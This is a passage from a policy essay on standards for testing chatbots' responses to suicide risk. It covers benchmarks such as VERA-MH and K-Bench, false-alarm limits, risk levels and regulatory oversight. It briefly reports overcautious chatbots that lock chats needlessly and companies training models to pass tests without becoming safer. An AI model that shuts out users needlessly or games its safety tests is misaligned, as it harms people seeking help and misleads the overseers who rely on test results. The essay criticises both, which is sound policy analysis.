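| People at risk whom it misses | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| False alarms | 900 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Score if only missed cases count | 100% | 95% |
| Score if both errors count equally | 50% | 95% |

The last row averages the share of at-risk people recognised and the share of other people left alone. A chatbot that locks every chat scores 50%, the same as one that tosses a coin, which is fair because it doesn't distinguish at-risk people from others.

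If a company's score depends only on missed cases, interrupting more people can never lower its score, so the easiest way to improve is to reduce the threshold. Once false alarms also count, the company has to build better detection or ask better questions.

A test that counts false alarms also needs enough safe users. If the score were the share of correct decisions, the chatbot that locks every chat would score 10% in the example above, but 90% in a test with VERA-MH's mix, where nine users in ten are at risk. The chatbot that asks would score 95% in both. VERA-MH doesn't score chatbots this way, but its ten safe users still provide only 20 conversations. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in 20 independent conversations could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. With K-Bench's 40 risk-free cases, the limit is about 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would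 take about 300 conversations without a false alarm.

### Levels of autonomy

Trister, the Verily executive who spoke to the FDA's advisers about liability, proposed classifying health chatbots by how independently they work. He based the idea on the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for vehicles, which run from no automation to a car that can drive itself anywhere. According to the FDA's summary, he argued that the field needs common terms before it can create consistent tests and safety standards. The examples in his slides, *Best practices and lessons learned from other fields of AI* (Trister, 2025), range from a wellness coach to an autonomous "AI Doctor". He was giving his own views, not Verily's.

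The vehicle scale is useful because it specifies who must act when the software reaches its limits. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. At level 4, it has to reach safety without help. A similar scale for chatbots could record whether a clinician reads every message, only flagged ones, or none. In Therabot's trial, staff stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. A general-purpose chatbot that shows a phone number is relying on a person to take over, as a level 3 car does, but nobody is supervising the conversation.

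Autonomy levels could determine what a company must provide when its product interrupts a conversation, but they do not settle when it should interrupt. A company whose product has no clinician would need another way to bring in a person. The level should depend on who actually responds, because otherwise a company could advertise a wellness coach as supervised and leave users alone with it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that it is still disputed whether a person must always be involved.

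### What the standard would have to specify

A usable standard has to start with levels of risk. Clinicians rating conversations for VERA-MH and K-Bench used the same four labels: none, low, high and imminent. The table adapts K-Bench's definitions to suicide risk and gives a suggested minimum response for each level.

| Risk | What the user has expressed | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death as a subject, with no sign of personal risk | Answer the request, and ask what the user means if it is unclear |
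| Low | Passive ideation or distress, without a plan or intent | Acknowledge it, ask directly about suicide, give a crisis referral and continue |
| High | Active ideation, without an immediate plan or intent | Also ask about plans, intent and means, help the user contact someone, and ask again later |
| Imminent | Intent to act soon, or preparations to do so | Also urge immediate contact with emergency help, bring in a person where possible, and stay until somebody takes over |

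Each response adds to the one above it to limit the effect of small errors in judging risk. Vowels and colleagues found that most disagreements among clinicians were between neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent. If a chatbot mistakes imminent danger for high risk under this scheme, the user still gets a direct question, a referral and an open chat. If the standard required a locked chat at one level and ordinary conversation at the next, the same mistake would matter much more.

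The standard needs limits on both missed cases and needless interventions, with separate limits for each type of response. A regulator might tolerate many needless referrals, far fewer needless refusals or alerts to relatives, and almost no needlessly ended conversations. For missed cases, the strictest limit should apply to users who state outright that they intend to act. A single combined score would let a company offset its failures to respond to these users by reducing needless interventions with everyone else.

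After a user declines a referral, the chatbot should ask what stands in the way, suggest another source of help if there is one, keep the phone number available and return to the subject if the risk rises. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots rarely asked about obstacles. Nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, so the standard shouldn't specify how many times.

The standard should set separate conditions for ending a conversation. It could allow a chatbot to stop when a person has taken over, or when the chatbot's replies have become harmful and the company cannot correct them in time. It should not allow a word or a classifier score to lock a chat automatically. Message and time limits should not apply during a crisis. If a chatbot has to stop, it should explain why and leave the user with a working route to help. The Compassionate Completion Standard offers wording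 for this, but it needs testing before use.

Vowels and colleagues list what a service must settle before it escalates a conversation to a human: who responds, when responsibility passes to a clinician, how to find suitable local services, what follow-up the user gets, and how to protect what the user disclosed. The list should also include staffing. At the FDA meeting, Chase Chick, who runs a company whose app brings in licensed counsellors, said that rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. Otherwise, a company could hire one clinician for a million people and claim to provide oversight.

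Monitoring after release should count it as an adverse event when the chatbot wrongly shuts out a user, as well as when it misses that a user is in danger. Szoke and colleagues argue for a monitor separate from the chatbot, partly because overly aggressive filters inside a therapy chatbot can make it useless. The monitor also needs checking, since theirs made at least one mistake in 22 of 100 test transcripts when it looked for eight kinds of behaviour, and in nine when it looked only for those involving harm. Staff could not read every message on a large scale, but classifiers could choose conversations for human review, as Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest.

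Companies would also have to retest whenever they change the product, even if the underlying model stays the same. When Vowels and colleagues added instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support, the risk score rose in 24 of 61 comparisons and fell in 37. One small model's score rose 18 points, and another model's fell six. Letting models reason for longer lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. The tests should also cover the finished app, because VERA-MH and K-Bench assess the model's text without the company's banners, filters or human reviewers.

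Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should retest products. Jacobson wanted developers to test continuously while the agency audited their methods. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing products. Her objection is weaker if a standard lists the changes that trigger a retest and automated tests are cheap. Running VERA-MH on one company's model cost about $220 in May 2026, although testing a whole app with human reviewers would cost far more.

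### What can be the same everywhere

Companies everywhere could use the same definitions, test methods and report format. If they used one definition of imminent danger, a missed case would mean the same thing in every company's report. Each company could report the product version, the number of test conversations, the missed cases at each level of risk, and the false alarms for each type of response. People could then compare products even where regulators set different limits.

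The limits may need to vary by product, since people in danger make up a smaller share of users on a general-purpose chatbot than on a mental-health application. A mental-health application can also ask about suicide more readily, because its users expect to discuss their mental health.

Age changes both the evidence needed and the people a company can alert. For users aged 21 and under, the FDA's advisers wanted much stronger evidence and continuous oversight by clinicians. It may make sense to alert a 14-year-old's parent, but a 40-year-old should choose who is alerted.

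Countries differ in language, law and services. *VERA-MH* acknowledges that its simulated users mainly reflect American life and values, and warns against relying on automated translation because indirect references to suicide vary. K-Bench's conversations are also in English. A test that works in the United States may miss a common expression of despair in Lebanon or Japan.

A rule requiring a live connection to a crisis counsellor would be impossible to follow where no such service exists. An international standard could instead set the aim of getting the user to a trained person or, failing that, to someone they trust, and each country could specify how. Some duties should be the same everywhere, such as never encouraging suicide and never discouraging a user from confiding in another person.

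### The case against a common standard

The most serious objection is that a standard could lock in untested practices. No trial has compared ending a conversation with continuing it, and *VERA-MH* acknowledges that new evidence could change its guidance dramatically. FirstAidBench, a small project, avoids the problem by staying neutral. Its *Technical Report* says its test does not penalise a chatbot either for moving quickly to human support or for asking limited follow-up questions, because experts still disagree about the two approaches.

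VERA-MH marks a chatbot down if it fails to establish whether a user is suicidal or unsafe. Half of the 90 conversations in the study by Bentley and colleagues got the worst rating for confirming risk for this reason. Common Sense Media wants a chatbot to send a distressed teenager to human help without inviting further conversation. A developer who followed that advice strictly would probably fail VERA-MH. Even if VERA-MH's simulated users are adults, a company that serves both adults and teenagers would still have to choose between the two approaches.

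Asking directly is better supported by evidence than ending the chat, so VERA-MH's choice is defensible. A standard could require well-supported practices and mark the rest as provisional. It should have an expiry date and allow supervised trials of other approaches. Otherwise, researchers might be unable to test whether the standard was wrong.

Companies with something to sell have written many of the tests. Besides Spring Health and Kivira Health, these companies include Sword Health, which developed MindEval (Pennic, 2025, *Sword Health Launches MindEval*). GeekWire reports that Mpathic, which helps AI companies test their models for dangerous responses, released a benchmark and found that leading models still fell short of what clinicians consider adequate. That finding may well be true, but it also benefits Mpathic's business. A company that provides care may likewise favour rules that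 its own product already meets.

Excluding companies would lose much of the practical knowledge, since few others have run these systems. It would be better to let companies propose tests and supply data, but have other people choose the final questions and run the tests. VERA-MH's developers took a step in this direction by inviting public comments for 60 days, though Spring Health still decided what to do with the comments.

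Companies can also train their models to pass a test without making them safer. VERA-MH publishes its code and simulated users, so anyone can check the test or prepare a model for it. K-Bench keeps its cases private, which makes cheating harder but means outsiders have to trust its developers. One of them has since joined OpenAI, whose models K-Bench ranks. The paper states that he finished his work on K-Bench before joining and that OpenAI was not involved.

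A standard's rules and sample cases could be public, while an independent body keeps the actual test cases private and replaces them regularly. Even then, simulated users may be easier to handle than real ones. In VERA-MH's validation study, clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users disclosed their thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Checking real conversations, with users' consent, would show whether applications that score well on the test also protect real users.

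### Who could set the acceptable error rate

Even a perfect test cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. In the example of 1,000 people, let a false alarm count as 1 and a missed case as w. Locking every chat then costs 900, while asking costs 5w + 45. Locking is better when

5w + 45 > 900, or w > 171.

Someone would therefore lock every chat if they thought a missed case was 200 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if they thought it was 100 times as bad. This calculation favours locking, because it counts a needless referral as heavily as a needless lockout and assumes that locking the chat helps everyone at risk. Better evidence could correct those assumptions, but how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm would remain a value judgement.

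Clinicians have no special authority over that judgement, though they are the best people to define the risk levels and check the test cases. At the FDA meeting, Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested overseeing chatbots much as the professions credential clinicians. Reviewers would assess the development team and read real or simulated conversations. Professional organisations might then issue licences, and monitoring would continue after that. This would bring in clinicians' valuable experience, but they have an interest in the outcome because chatbots may compete with them for patients.

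A public authority has the strongest claim to set the error limits, because it answers to the people who bear the risk, and courts can review its decisions. It should hear from people who have been suicidal, bereaved families, crisis line staff, and users whom chatbots have cut off without good reason. The last group is easy to overlook because they rarely appear in lawsuits or adverse event records. The authority should publish the weight it gives each type of error, so people who disagree know what to challenge.

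An international body such as ISO could maintain the common definitions and reporting rules, while national regulators set the limits on missed cases and locked chats and independent laboratories run the tests. In the United States, no federal agency clearly has the regulator's role for general-purpose chatbots, but Congress could give it to the FDA or another agency, with the power to demand test results and to act when a company exceeds either limit. Until then, a voluntary standard could make companies' figures comparable, but each company would still choose its own limits.
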